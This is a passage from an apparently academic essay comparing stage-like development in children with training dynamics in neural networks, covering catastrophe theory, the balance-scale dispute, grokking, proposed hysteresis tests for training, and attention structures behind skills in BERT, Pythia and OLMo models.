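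*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Lajoie, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) also found phases in the geometry of representations in OLMo and Pythia models while the loss fell almost steadily. As with the phase diagram, researchers would need a separate test to show that a change in geometry means the model has begun to compute something different.

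### A new component or a reorganised whole

Only some of the boundaries that Hoogland and colleagues placed in their two networks clearly mark a change in kind. The language model's first use of token positions and its formation of induction heads are changes in kind, as is the regression network's first use of the earlier rounds. But LR4 mostly continues what LR3 began, which looks like a change in amount, and neither network has a known new mechanism in its last span. Hoogland and colleagues expect qualitative changes to be more gradual in larger models.

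Even a clear change in kind may affect only one part of a network. In the toy model, when the plain pentagon gains a constant guess for the sixth input, its five arrows stay as they were. When it becomes a hexagon instead, all five have to change. The angle between neighbours narrows from 72 to 60 degrees, each arrow lengthens from 1.17 to 1.32, and each bias falls from −0.28 to −0.62. The first change adds a component and the second reorganises the whole network, but both raise the LLC from 7 to 8.5, so the size of the rise does not distinguish them.

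In language models, induction heads look more like a new component than a new organisation of the whole model, because reweighting the training data can nearly eliminate them or increase their number. Wang and Murfet retrained the small language model after changing how much weight its training gave to tokens that repeat an earlier pattern in the text. With no weight on these tokens, induction heads hardly formed. With the normal weight, the model usually had one, sometimes two, and with four times the weight it often had three.

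The early change in Pythia is a better candidate for a reorganised whole, because most of the tracked features changed direction around the same step. But each crosscoder describes a single layer, and a widespread change in features doesn't show that the parts depend on one another. For the later boundaries, the evidence so far is stronger for new abilities and components than for new stages in Piaget's sense.

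## Whether transitions are abrupt

A change in kind need not be abrupt, because a new kind of computation can develop slowly. Whether a transition is short relative to the periods around it is harder to check on a training run than it sounds, because researchers who divide runs by the local learning coefficient (LLC) use "stage" for the periods of change rather than the stable periods between them.

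### Two opposite meanings of "stage"

*Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task* (2003) describes children's reasoning as periods of fairly stable, rule-like behaviour with short transitions between them. Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004), in *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory*, likewise describe Piaget's stages as periods when a child's abilities are relatively stable. Hoogland and colleagues instead use "stage" for the periods of change between plateaus.

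This makes the criterion of abruptness useless as it stands. If the spans are the stages, the transitions are the plateaus, which the rule treats as single points, so every transition counts as abrupt whatever the network does. If the spans are the transitions, the stages are the plateaus, and every transition fails because none can be short relative to a point.

One solution is to compare each span's length with that of its neighbours. The rule uses the logarithm of the training step, so it makes sense to measure length both in steps and as the ratio of the span's last step to its first.

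| Span | Length in steps | Last step ÷ first step |
|---|---|---|
| LM2 | 5,600 | 7.2 |
| LM3 | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| LM4 | 8,500 | 2.0 |
| LM5 | 33,000 | 2.9 |
| LR2 | 39,000 | 40 |
| LR3 | 86,000 | 3.2 |
| LR4 | 194,000 | 2.5 |
| LR5 | 180,000 | 1.6 |

LM3 is the best candidate for an abrupt transition in the language model because it is shorter than both its neighbours, whether measured in steps or on a logarithmic scale. But previous-token heads only begin to form in LM3, and the ability they support, in-context learning, appears in LM4, which lasted 8,500 steps, exactly as long as all the training before it. In the regression network, whether LR2 or LR3 looks more abrupt depends on the measure. LR3 is more than twice as long as LR2 in steps, but LR2 is about three times as long as LR3 on a logarithmic scale.

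A better measure than the spans would be how long a behaviour's score takes to rise, compared with how long it stays level before and after. This ratio would still need careful interpretation, because the wait before the rise can depend on the size of the starting weights. Even a short rise could be continuous. Brainerd objected that nobody could tell a real discontinuity in a child's development from a continuous change that speeds up.

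### A jump from smooth causes

Van Der Maas and Molenaar answered this objection with catastrophe theory. Their main tool was the cusp model, which they set out in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* (1995) as the equation

*X*³ − *aX* − *b* = 0.

Here *X* is the behaviour, such as a child's test score, and *a* and *b* are slowly changing causes called control variables. For given values of *a* and *b*, the solutions are the values of *X* at which the behaviour can stay constant. The behaviour is like a ball that rolls through a landscape whose height at *X* is ¼*X*⁴ − ½*aX*² − *bX* and comes to rest at the bottom of a valley.

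If *a* is negative, the landscape has one valley, and changing *b* moves the valley smoothly to one side. If *a* is positive, there are two valleys with a hill between them whenever 27*b*² is less than 4*a*³. For *a* = 3, this means *b* is between −2 and 2. The table shows where the ball rests as *b* slowly rises from −3 to 3 and then falls again.

| *b* | *X* when *a* = −3 | *X* when *a* = 3, *b* rising | *X* when *a* = 3, *b* falling |
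|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.82 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −1 | −0.32 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0.32 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

With *a* = 3, the ball stays in the left-hand valley as *b* rises, although the valley gets shallower. When *b* passes 2, the valley disappears and the ball rolls from *X* = −1 to *X* = 2. When *b* falls again, the ball stays in the right-hand valley until *b* drops below −2. The behaviour jumps even though *b* changes smoothly and the equation contains no step.

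The model predicts several observable signs of such a jump, the catastrophe flags:

- Sudden jump: the behaviour changes greatly in response to a small change in a control variable.
- Bimodality: scores from many cases cluster around two values.
- Inaccessible region: the behaviour cannot rest at the values in between, which are those from −1 to 1 when *a* = 3.
- Hysteresis: the jump up and the jump back happen at different values of *b*.
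- Divergence: as *a* increases, one cluster of scores splits into two, so two children who start out nearly alike can end up far apart.
- Anomalous variance: behaviour fluctuates more near a jump, because the valley is getting shallower.

Two further flags concern disturbances, which have larger effects near a jump and take longer to fade.

Van der Maas and Molenaar considered two of the flags, bimodality and sudden jumps, necessary but not sufficient, because a fast but continuous change can also produce bimodality and look like a jump. They thought that hysteresis and divergence, by contrast, occur only in catastrophe models. In a later textbook chapter, the Santa Fe Institute's *Transitions in complex systems*, van der Maas is more cautious and writes that no single flag is sufficient, though several together can be convincing. He also reports that he often looked for separate clusters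 in measures of arithmetic learning and never found convincing ones, which made him rethink his hypothesis.

According to the same chapter, a chart of behaviour over time cannot show whether a change is discontinuous. A ball takes time to roll from one valley to another, so a discontinuous change may look exactly like a fast continuous one. One can tell them apart by no longer changing the control variable halfway through. The behaviour then stays at its intermediate value if the change is continuous, but keeps going until it reaches the next valley if the change is discontinuous. Small gradient steps therefore don't rule out a catastrophe in training, just as the ball's smooth path doesn't rule one out in the cusp model.

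One experiment in the chapter looked for an inaccessible region in adults. People had to make quick choices, and the reward was highest for getting 75% of them right. They could not settle at that level and instead switched between fast guessing and slower, accurate answers.

### The dispute over the balance scale

Most of the argument about whether networks show these flags concerns the balance-scale problem, in which a child sees weights on the two arms of a scale and has to say which side will go down. Children who follow Rule I compare only the number of weights on each side. Those who follow Rule II also compare the weights' distances from the centre if the numbers are equal. A problem with equal numbers of weights at unequal distances separates the two groups, because a child following Rule I will say that the scale balances.

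#### The children

Jansen and van der Maas tested 314 children aged six to ten for the first experiment in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (2001). Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007) describe how the hysteresis test worked in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*. Each side of the scale had two weights. The weights on the left stayed on the peg nearest the centre. Those on the right started one peg farther out, moved outwards one peg per problem until the two sides differed by five pegs, and then moved back. The researchers expected a larger difference in distance to be harder to overlook.

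Suppose a child first answers correctly when the difference reaches four pegs. If the child still answers correctly at three pegs but not at two as the difference shrinks again, the pattern is hysteresis. If the child keeps answering correctly to the end of the series, it is a sudden jump. A child who changes answers at the same difference in both directions may just be more sensitive to large differences than to small ones, so this pattern does not count as a flag.

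Seven children showed hysteresis and 26 showed a sudden jump. In a control series, where only the shade of the weights changed, no child showed hysteresis but nine showed a sudden jump. Scores on the other parts of the test were bimodal, with relatively few between the two peaks. Of the five flags tested, only divergence did not appear. The researchers had expected scores to split more sharply on problems with five weights a side than on problems with one, but the scores did not. Jansen and van der Maas concluded that the other four flags strongly supported a discontinuous transition.

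The evidence from the hysteresis test is weaker than it might seem from the finding of four flags out of five. Half of the 26 jumps happened when the difference went from one peg to two, the smallest increase in the series, and three of the seven cases of hysteresis involved a shift of only one peg. A child who answers somewhat inconsistently could produce a one-peg shift by chance, but would be about as likely to produce the reverse pattern, giving up the correct answer at a larger difference than the one at which it first appeared. Comparing the two counts would be a useful check, but the published categories place any children with the reverse pattern among 50 who were unclassified.

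Van der Maas and Molenaar provide longitudinal evidence from a different task. They gave 101 children a computer test of whether pouring a liquid into another glass changes its amount, in 11 sessions over seven months. In 24 of the children, the use of correct strategies increased sharply. The researchers lined up these children's scores at the moment of change and tested whether the scores depended on time or only on whether a session came before or after the change. Scores differed greatly before and after the change, and time had no significant additional effect. But the researchers had chosen these children for their sharp increases, and lining up the scores makes a step more visible. Since the sessions were about three weeks apart, the result shows mainly that the change took no more than a few weeks, which is abrupt for a seven-year-old but could still be continuous.

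#### The networks

The dispute concerns a small network that James McClelland published in 1989, with 20 input units for the weights and distances, four hidden units and two outputs. Raijmakers and colleagues tested it for stage transitions in 1996. According to Gobet's *Simulations of Stagewise Development with a Symbolic Architecture*, they looked for three signs of a stage transition between Rule I and Rule II: bimodality, an inaccessible region and a sudden jump. The network showed none of them. In a second experiment, they found that its learning resembled learning stimulus-response associations rather than rules. They concluded that such networks could not reproduce what catastrophe analysis had found in children.

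Gobet then applied the same three tests to EPAM, a program that learns by adding branches to a tree of yes-or-no tests. Its learning is discrete by design, since a branch is either there or not. But in the four runs Gobet analysed, the scores did not form two clear clusters, some fell in the middle, and the regression showed no significant jump. Four runs are few, and Gobet calls the results preliminary, but they suggest that a system can change in discrete steps and still fail the tests. Raijmakers and colleagues' result therefore does not prove that the 1989 network changes continuously.

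Schapiro and McClelland also challenged the tests. They gave the 1989 network nearly the same problems as the 314 children and tested it after each round of training from the fifth to the sixtieth. The network's scores were bimodal after all, with peaks in the same places as the children's. Bimodality can depend on which sessions researchers include. Suppose a researcher trained the linear network on a pattern of strength 1, with a starting value of 0.001, and saved checkpoints at equal intervals between times 0 and 10. At 78% of those checkpoints, the network would have learned either less than 10% of the pattern or more than 90%. A researcher who saved checkpoints only between times 2.35 and 4.55 would find none in either range.

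The original network could not show hysteresis or a sudden jump, because nothing in it changed during a test. Schapiro and McClelland therefore added a little random noise and let the network adjust its attention to weight and distance after each answer. If the network leaned towards "right side down" and gave that answer, the adjustment made it lean that way more strongly on the next similar problem. They ran 30 such networks through a total of 1,680 test sessions.

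| Pattern | Children (314) | Original network (560 sessions) | Extended network (1,680 sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Same switching point in both directions | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| Sudden jump in the control series | 2.9% | 0% | 0.4% |

The extended network showed the same four flags as the children, at similar rates. Schapiro and McClelland argue that its knowledge nevertheless changes gradually, and conclude that incremental change can produce the flags. Most of the network's jumps, like the children's, came at small differences in distance, where a slight increase in sensitivity is enough to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

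A defender of the flags could reply that the extended network is less continuous than it seems. Its adjustment depends on its answer, which is all or nothing, and each answer makes the same answer more likely next time. This self-reinforcement can create two stable states, and the hysteresis may be a correct sign of them. Even then, it would reflect only what happens over nine test problems. The network's connections changed in training but not during testing, so the hysteresis came from short-term attention and not from the development of Rule II. Similarly, hysteresis in a test session may show that a child's attention tends to persist, without showing how the child's understanding grew over the preceding years.

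The network's match to the children is also imperfect. Eleven children jumped only when the difference reached four or five pegs, while the network never jumped at a difference of four, the largest it was given. Among the children who started at the Rule I score and improved by the end of the session, 43% went straight to the Rule II score or higher, compared with 11% for the network. Schapiro and McClelland accept that some children may change abruptly, perhaps because they adopt an explicit rule.

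Jansen and colleagues report that the model in *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task*, which is built on explicit rules, also produces hysteresis. They had criticised connectionist models for being unable to learn without feedback on their errors, but the extended network, published two years later, removed that objection. Because both a rule-based model and a graded one can produce hysteresis, finding it in children doesn't decide between them.

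Jansen and colleagues' own experiment, with 420 children, gives clearer evidence about speed. After a short series of problems in which the difference in distance grew, nearly half of the children who had used Rule I moved to Rule II, whether or not they were given the correct answers. In a control group that was given no answers, 6% did. The change happened within one session, which is brief compared with the years that children spend using Rule I. The transition can therefore be abrupt in the psychologists' ordinary sense, but whether it is truly discontinuous remains an open question.

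### What could jump in training

Some neural networks have true discontinuities. Raijmakers and Molenaar describe a model of growing nerve cells in which the connections strengthen gradually and the average activity then jumps to a higher level. This happens because the cells excite one another in a loop, which can settle at either low or high activity. A transformer has no such loop within a single prediction. Its probabilities are a continuous function of its parameters, so a small enough change in the parameters cannot make the probabilities jump. If training contains a catastrophe, it must be a sudden change in where the parameters settle.

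To apply the cusp model, researchers also need a control variable, and an ordinary training run has no obvious one. The training data and loss function usually stay the same throughout, so the ball rolls through a fixed landscape, whereas in the cusp model it rests in a valley until the landscape changes beneath it. Training time is a poor substitute because stopping training leaves every network where it is, so the test of stopping halfway would class every change as continuous. Better candidates are things a researcher can adjust, such as the mix of training data or the strength of weight decay, a common technique that pulls every parameter towards zero.

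The linear network shows how this works. Suppose it has to learn one pattern of strength *s*, its two connections both have strength *X*, and weight decay has strength γ. Training settles where

*X*³ − (*s* − γ)*X* = 0.

This is the cusp equation with *a* = *s* − γ and *b* = 0. If weight decay, γ, is greater than the pattern's strength, *s*, the network learns nothing. As γ falls below *s*, the strength with which the network reproduces the pattern, *X*², grows steadily from zero, with no jump or hysteresis.

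A third layer changes the result. The network now reproduces the pattern with strength *X*³, and training settles where

*X*²(*s* − *X*³) − γ*X* = 0.

If *s* = 1 and γ is raised slowly from zero after the network has learned the pattern, the learned strength declines from 1 to 0.25, then collapses to zero when γ passes 0.47. Lowering γ again does not restore it. While *X* is small, the pull towards the pattern is proportional to *X*², which is weaker than weight decay's pull of γ*X*, so the network stays at zero unless something pushes it away. The network therefore has a sudden jump, an inaccessible region and hysteresis. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Ziyin and Ueda, 2022) proves a more general version of this contrast between networks with one hidden layer and networks with more.

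Without weight decay, both linear networks learn the pattern along an S-shaped curve if they start from small weights. A researcher could not tell from these curves alone that only one of the networks can jump.

### Two groups of finished models

Modern networks provide more data on bimodality than on any other flag, because Zhao and colleagues repeated their training runs many times. Their addition experiment used 200 seeds at each model size. None of the smallest models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits could add 40-digit numbers. Runs split into successes and failures once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. A second experiment, on counting, used 250 seeds per size. As the models got larger, the score jumped for one seed and rose in nearly a straight line for another.

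The 80 language models trained further on news and multiple-choice questions split into the two groups when questions made up 10% of the data. At 5%, most of the models scored near zero, and above 20%, all 80 scored at about the level of guessing or better. The scoring exaggerates the gap at 10%, since a model gets about a quarter of the questions right as soon as it learns to answer with a valid letter. But the loss at 10% was also bimodal (*p* < 0.001 on a test for more than one peak). The models' ordinary training loss had a single peak, so the split was specific to the new skill.

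These are differences between runs, and as with the linear network, runs can end up in two groups without any of them having jumped. Runs can also differ in what they learn. In a border town, for example, nearly every child may grow up speaking one of two languages rather than a mixture. The children fall into two distinct groups, but each learned gradually and none needed to switch languages.

Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, as English does, and the other moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. From "The dog that can bark has slept", the first rule gives "Has the dog that can bark slept?" and the second gives "Can the dog that bark has slept?" On test sentences where the rules give different answers, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. A model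 that scored 0% had fully learned the first-auxiliary rule, which is wrong for English. Its final score gives no evidence that it ever used the main-auxiliary rule or will switch to it.

The result resembles divergence more than a sudden jump. With three layers, the scores formed a single cluster around 70%. With six, they split into clusters at the two extremes. The cusp model predicts this split as *a* increases, if network depth corresponds to *a*. Children on the balance scale task did not show divergence. The comparison is loose, though, because the three- and six-layer models are separate networks, and divergence concerns a single system whose control variable changes.

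Researchers would need to save checkpoints throughout all 80 runs to find out whether scores jumped within individual runs. They could then continue training from checkpoints with intermediate scores. If the middle is inaccessible, those models should soon move to one extreme or the other, even when the data mix stays fixed. Testing for anomalous variance would also require checkpoints throughout training, because the relevant variation is between neighbouring checkpoints of one run. The spread between seeds may be large midway through a transition merely because some runs are ahead of others.

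### Grokking

The best-known abrupt change within a training run is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 is 7. They trained the network with weight decay on 30% of the possible sums. It soon answered these correctly, but its loss on the remaining sums stayed high for thousands of passes through the training data and then dropped sharply.

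The team worked out the method the trained network used. It represents each number as a set of angles, combines the angles using trigonometric identities, and reads off the answer. The method relies on only a few frequencies, so the team could measure how far it had developed at any checkpoint. They calculated the loss after keeping only those frequencies in the network's output. They also removed those frequencies and calculated the loss on the training examples, which shows how well the network can do by memory alone.

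On these measures, training had three periods. The network memorised examples until about epoch 1,400. It then built up the trigonometric method until about epoch 9,400. During this second period, its performance without that method got steadily worse, while the loss on new sums stayed high. Between about epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers. The loss on new sums dropped in this last period, after the trigonometric method was largely in place.

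The network's behaviour changed late and fast because it depended on both developing a method for new sums and losing the memorised answers. The method had been developing for some 8,000 epochs, but the memorised answers hid it by interfering with the network's responses to new sums. An abrupt change in behaviour is therefore poor evidence of an abrupt change inside the network. Gopalani and Hu's attention patterns, which improved while the loss was level, also support this conclusion.

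Even the behaviour changes less abruptly than its reputation suggests. The final period lasted about half as long as all the training before it, though the loss fell during only part of that time. The researchers could define their measures only after they knew the network's finished method. The measures show that this method developed gradually, but they might miss some other internal change that was abrupt.

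In *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for the delay. They argue that the general method is slower to learn than memorisation but can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. Memorising needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the general method needs about the same, so there should be a critical dataset size below which memorising needs smaller weights than the general method. They tested this by taking networks that had already grokked and training them further on fewer examples. Below the critical size, the networks lost much of their ability to answer new sums, which the team called ungrokking.

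### A hysteresis test for training

Ungrokking is half of a hysteresis test, because it follows a network in one direction only. A complete test would have four steps:

1. Choose a control variable, such as the number of training examples, the share of one type of text or the strength of weight decay.
2. Train a network at one extreme until it settles.
3. Change the variable by a small amount, continue training the same network until it settles again, and record its behaviour. Repeat up to the other extreme.
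4. Return by the same route and compare the values at which the behaviour switched.

The main risk is that researchers change the variable before the network has settled, which makes its behaviour lag in both directions and look like hysteresis. Psychologists have a similar problem with people who are slow to report a change in what they see. The Santa Fe Institute chapter describes a study that dealt with this by varying the length of the trials and asking for a response only at the end. Researchers can do the equivalent for networks by repeating the test with longer training at each value. As training gets longer, the gap between the two directions should shrink towards zero if it is only a lag, but level off above zero if it is true hysteresis.

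A negative result would also not rule out a real transition. Gradient training on random batches is noisy, and enough noise can push a system out of the shallower valley early, so that it switches at about the same point in both directions. An ideal Bayesian learner would show no hysteresis, because it always favours the solution with the lowest free energy, whatever it favoured before. The transitions that singular learning theory predicts could therefore occur without hysteresis. Similarly, on Varma and colleagues' account, a network that always ends up with the more efficient method should gain and lose the general method at the same dataset size.

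Schapiro and McClelland's simulations tested a network for hysteresis, but they varied the problems during testing and left the trained connections unchanged. No study that divides a language model's training into stages appears to have tested for hysteresis in training itself. A test on the small language model could start with the weight given to tokens that repeat an earlier pattern, since Wang and Murfet have shown that induction heads hardly form when this weight is zero. Researchers could lower the weight until a trained model loses its induction heads, then raise it and see whether they return at the value where they disappeared.

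## Whether behaviours and structures change at the same time

Piaget's theory implies that a child should get amount, weight and volume right in the clay test at about the same time, because one mental structure supports all three answers. This prediction combines the claim that several behaviours change together with the claim that a behaviour changes when the structure behind it does. Psychologists could test only the first claim, but researchers who study networks can test both.

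Either claim can be true without the other. If a network learns a hundred skills at a hundred different times, and each skill appears at the same time as its own attention head, then structure and behaviour always change together, but there is no stage. If researchers change the learning rate partway through a run, many scores may improve at once even though the skills have nothing in common except the training procedure.

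### What a coincidence is worth

Hoogland and colleagues found that the spans in their language model's training roughly coincide with changes in its behaviour and structure. But a change falling within a span is only weak evidence that the span is a stage. The five spans cover the whole run, so every change would fall within one of them even if someone had placed the boundaries at random.

A stricter claim is that a measure starts or stops changing near one of the boundaries, which are at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. If "near" means within 10%, the window around step 900 runs from 810 to 990. On a logarithmic axis every window has the same width, ln(1.1/0.9), or about 0.20, so the four together cover 0.80. The axis from step 100 to the end of the run at step 50,000 is ln(500), or 6.21, long. A start or stop at a random point on this axis therefore has a 13% chance of falling near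 a boundary.

The result depends on where the axis starts and how wide the windows are:

| Window around each boundary | Chance rate, axis from step 1 | Chance rate, axis from step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 7% | 13% |
| ±25% | 17% | 29% |
| ±50% | 29% | 51% |

With narrow windows, a single match is mildly surprising. With the widest windows, it is about as surprising as a coin landing heads.

The number of measures also matters. Hoogland and colleagues fixed the boundaries before searching for changes that matched them, so they could not have moved the boundaries to fit the changes. But a search through many measures will find some matches by luck. With five independent measures and a chance rate of 13%, the probability that at least one falls near a boundary is about 50%, and with ten it is 75%. If researchers chose ten measures in advance, four or more would match by luck only about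 3% of the time, so four matches would be fairly good evidence. They would need more matches if the measures were related, as the scores for previous-token heads and induction heads are.

Sometimes a structure and a behaviour change at the same time only because of how they are defined. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses a simplified transformer with three parameters that matter. It counts an induction head as present once all three exceed ½, and dates in-context learning to the same moment. This makes it easier to calculate how long learning takes, but it means that the structure and the behaviour cannot emerge at different times. The three parameters always pass ½ one after another, so the induction head is dated to when the last one does.

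### Grammar before and after its structure

Better evidence comes from changing the structure and checking whether the behaviour changes too. Chen and colleagues did this in 2023 with BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They measured its structure by how often its attention heads picked out the word to which a given word is grammatically linked. They measured its behaviour with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of sentence pairs in which only one sentence of each pair is grammatical. The model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

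In normal training, the structure score rose first and the grammar score second, both during the same steep drop in the loss. Chen and colleagues do not give the exact gap, but the drop lasted only about 10,000 steps, so the two rises would look almost simultaneous on a chart of all 300,000 steps. To check whether the rises were sudden only because of larger parameter updates, the team replotted the scores against how far the parameters had moved, and the rises were still sudden.

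The team then added a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

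The penalty does not seem to have hurt grammar only by making the model worse in general, because the rewarded model (second row) had an even higher loss and kept its grammar score. The penalised model still learned some grammar, since it scored above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but it never showed the usual sudden rise.

Under the penalty, the model's loss began to drop at about step 6,000, much earlier than usual, and the model seemed to rely more on distant words instead. When the team lifted the penalty early enough, the grammatical attention pattern still appeared, sometimes earlier and more strongly than in normal training, but when they waited too long, it never appeared suddenly. Whenever the pattern appeared, the model's grammar improved afterwards. This is much stronger evidence that the grammar depends on the attention pattern, or on something closely tied to it, than seeing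 the two coincide once in normal training.

Across 25 finished BERT models that differed in their seeds, the structure score did not correlate with the grammar score, so comparing finished models would have missed this link. Chen and colleagues suggest that the attention pattern may only need to reach a certain level before grammar can improve. A structure can therefore be necessary for a behaviour even if strengthening it further doesn't improve the behaviour.

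Barez and colleagues describe a similar intervention on induction heads. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had found that induction heads and in-context learning appear in the same part of training. They then built the function of the previous-token head directly into the attention calculation, which allows an induction mechanism to form in a single layer. One-layer models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Disabling an induction head in a finished model would show only that in-context learning now depends on that head, not that the head's formation produced the ability.

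Chen and colleagues also warn that sparse checkpoints can make separate changes look simultaneous. In normal training, BERT's predictions seemed to improve at the same time for short and long stretches of text. In the penalised model, they improved one after another, starting with the longest stretches. But the normal model improved later in training, when the team saved checkpoints less often, so several successive changes could have happened between two checkpoints.

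### One skill and its attention heads

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the structure behind individual skills in Pythia models. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds of each. They tested four skills, each with a single example:

- copying the end of a string of numbers that appeared earlier in the text
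- completing a word that appeared earlier, such as "attention" after "atten"
- continuing a numbered list
- working out which of two people in a sentence receives something

A skill counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's most probable next token was correct. Models that differed only in their random seeds learned the same skill at very different times. Some small models never learned to copy, but the models trained from all ten seeds did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned earlier on average.

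The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. Probability is continuous, so the jump did not come from all-or-nothing scoring. However, after step 512 the Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the jump could have been a smooth rise over several hundred steps.

To find the cause, the team compared the first checkpoint that had the skill with the one just before it:

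1. Run the same text through both checkpoints and record where each attention head in the later one attends.
2. In the earlier checkpoint, force one head to attend to the same places, and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Measure how much the probability of the right token rises, and repeat for every head. Leave out heads that are merely moving their attention to the first token.
4. Force the 16 most effective heads to use their later patterns all at once.

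The last step recovered most of the gain. In the copying task, one important head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, and the model needed both. The team chose the heads by their effect on the same example, so some gain was to be expected, but its size is still good evidence that the attention patterns were what the earlier checkpoint lacked.

The result also means that the earlier network's other parameters were mostly ready to turn the information into a correct answer once its heads attended to the right places. So the skill appeared with the last part of its structure, after other parts had developed. This supports the link between structure and behaviour, but not the idea that everything behind a skill changes at once.

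#### From one skill to several

These experiments leave open whether different skills appear together, because Baherwani and colleagues did not report whether the networks that learned to copy early also learned to continue lists early. That comparison would be a good test of concurrence. If both skills belong to one stage, and some networks reach the stage sooner than others, the networks that learn one skill early should also learn the other early. With ten seeds, the rank correlation between the times at which the two skills are learned would have to be above about 0.65 to be convincing. Skills that share a component, such as a previous-token head, would be a poor choice for this test, because their timing could correlate without the skills belonging to any wider stage.

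The team's experiment with an artificial puzzle gives some evidence against concurrence. A one-layer transformer received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Producing each new bit was a separate skill. The 16 skills were equally common and of the same kind, yet the network learned them in separate jumps. In one jump that the researchers examined, two attention heads narrowed their attention to the right input bits just as the loss fell. Structure and behaviour changed together for that skill, but the other skills changed at other times.

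Real models also learn different skills at very different points in training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* followed 91 tasks and found that models learn copying early and multi-step arithmetic late. This is weak evidence against stages, though, because few theorists would assign such different tasks to the same stage.

### Sixty-seven kinds of grammar

Grammar is a fairer test of whether behaviours change together than a mixture of copying and arithmetic. BERT's scores on most kinds of grammar in the BLiMP collection improved clearly at about the time its average score began to rise. Penalising the attention pattern for part of training also affected these scores in similar ways. This is the best evidence here that several behaviours change together because they share a structure, although the checkpoints were sparse, which may make the changes look closer in time than they were.

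Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, dated the change in each kind of grammar separately in a different model. They trained Meta's OPT model on 100 million words for 30,800 steps and measured how much less probable it rated ungrammatical sentences than grammatical ones. They used two algorithms to find the change point in each of the 67 resulting curves. The first, CUSUM, picks the checkpoint where the averages before and after it differ most. The second, from the software library ruptures, divides the curve where doing so leaves the least variation within each part.

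| Model's preference | Kinds of grammar | Average change point, CUSUM | Average change point, ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, correct late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

Manna and colleagues conclude that a critical period of organisation culminates at around steps 5,000 to 7,000. Many of the averages lie in or near that range, but only two of the 67 individual CUSUM dates fall within it. The dates run from step 350 to step 30,000, with 41 at or before step 2,300 and 20 at step 17,000 or later.

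The dates from ruptures are much closer together, between steps 3,450 and 9,750. But they fall on only five checkpoints, even though the team had saved others in between, so some kinds of grammar that share a date may have changed at different times.

The CUSUM dates may exaggerate how far apart the changes were. If a curve rises by the same amount from each checkpoint to the next, the CUSUM formula gives every candidate checkpoint the same value. If the curve rises quickly and then slowly, the formula picks the earliest checkpoint allowed, and if it rises slowly and then quickly, the formula picks the latest. Gradual changes with slightly different shapes could therefore be dated to opposite ends of the run. The study shows that the 67 curves differ, but the two algorithms' results differ too much to settle whether the changes happened at the same time.

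A model can also pass a change point without mastering the behaviour. In 24 kinds of grammar, the model on average preferred the wrong sentence both early and late in training. Manna and colleagues suspect that the model relies on pairs of neighbouring words early in training. For example, "is about" is far more common than "is irritating", so the model prefers the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to" to "Patrick is irritating to talk to". They judged by hand that word pairs could explain the direction of the preference in 42 of the 44 kinds they thought suitable for the comparison. If they are right, one simple strategy shifts many behaviours early in training, some of them in the wrong direction. These behaviours would in a sense be changing together, but because of a shared shortcut rather than a shared understanding of grammar.

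### Two structures far apart

Structures can also form at different times. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared induction heads with attention sinks, which are heads that send much of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. Researchers sometimes treat both as part of one early development of attention. Xu followed them in three models with about a billion active parameters, using ten checkpoints of each.

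In the model OLMo, induction heads were in place by 23 billion training tokens, but attention sinks did not make up half of all heads until 264 billion. In its sister model OLMoE, the figures were 20 billion and 419 billion. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads may have formed earlier. Sparse checkpoints can't easily explain gaps this large.

Claims about the speed of a change need more care. In the same data, the share of OLMo's heads that were attention sinks rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints. Xu calls this a sharp transition, but the checkpoints are at 117 billion and 264 billion tokens, so the change could have taken longer than all the training before it.

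The set of induction heads also changed after it first formed. Some early heads faded and others replaced them, and of all the heads in the early or final group, only about a third were in both. A behaviour can therefore persist while the components that produce it change.

### Horizontal *décalage* in networks

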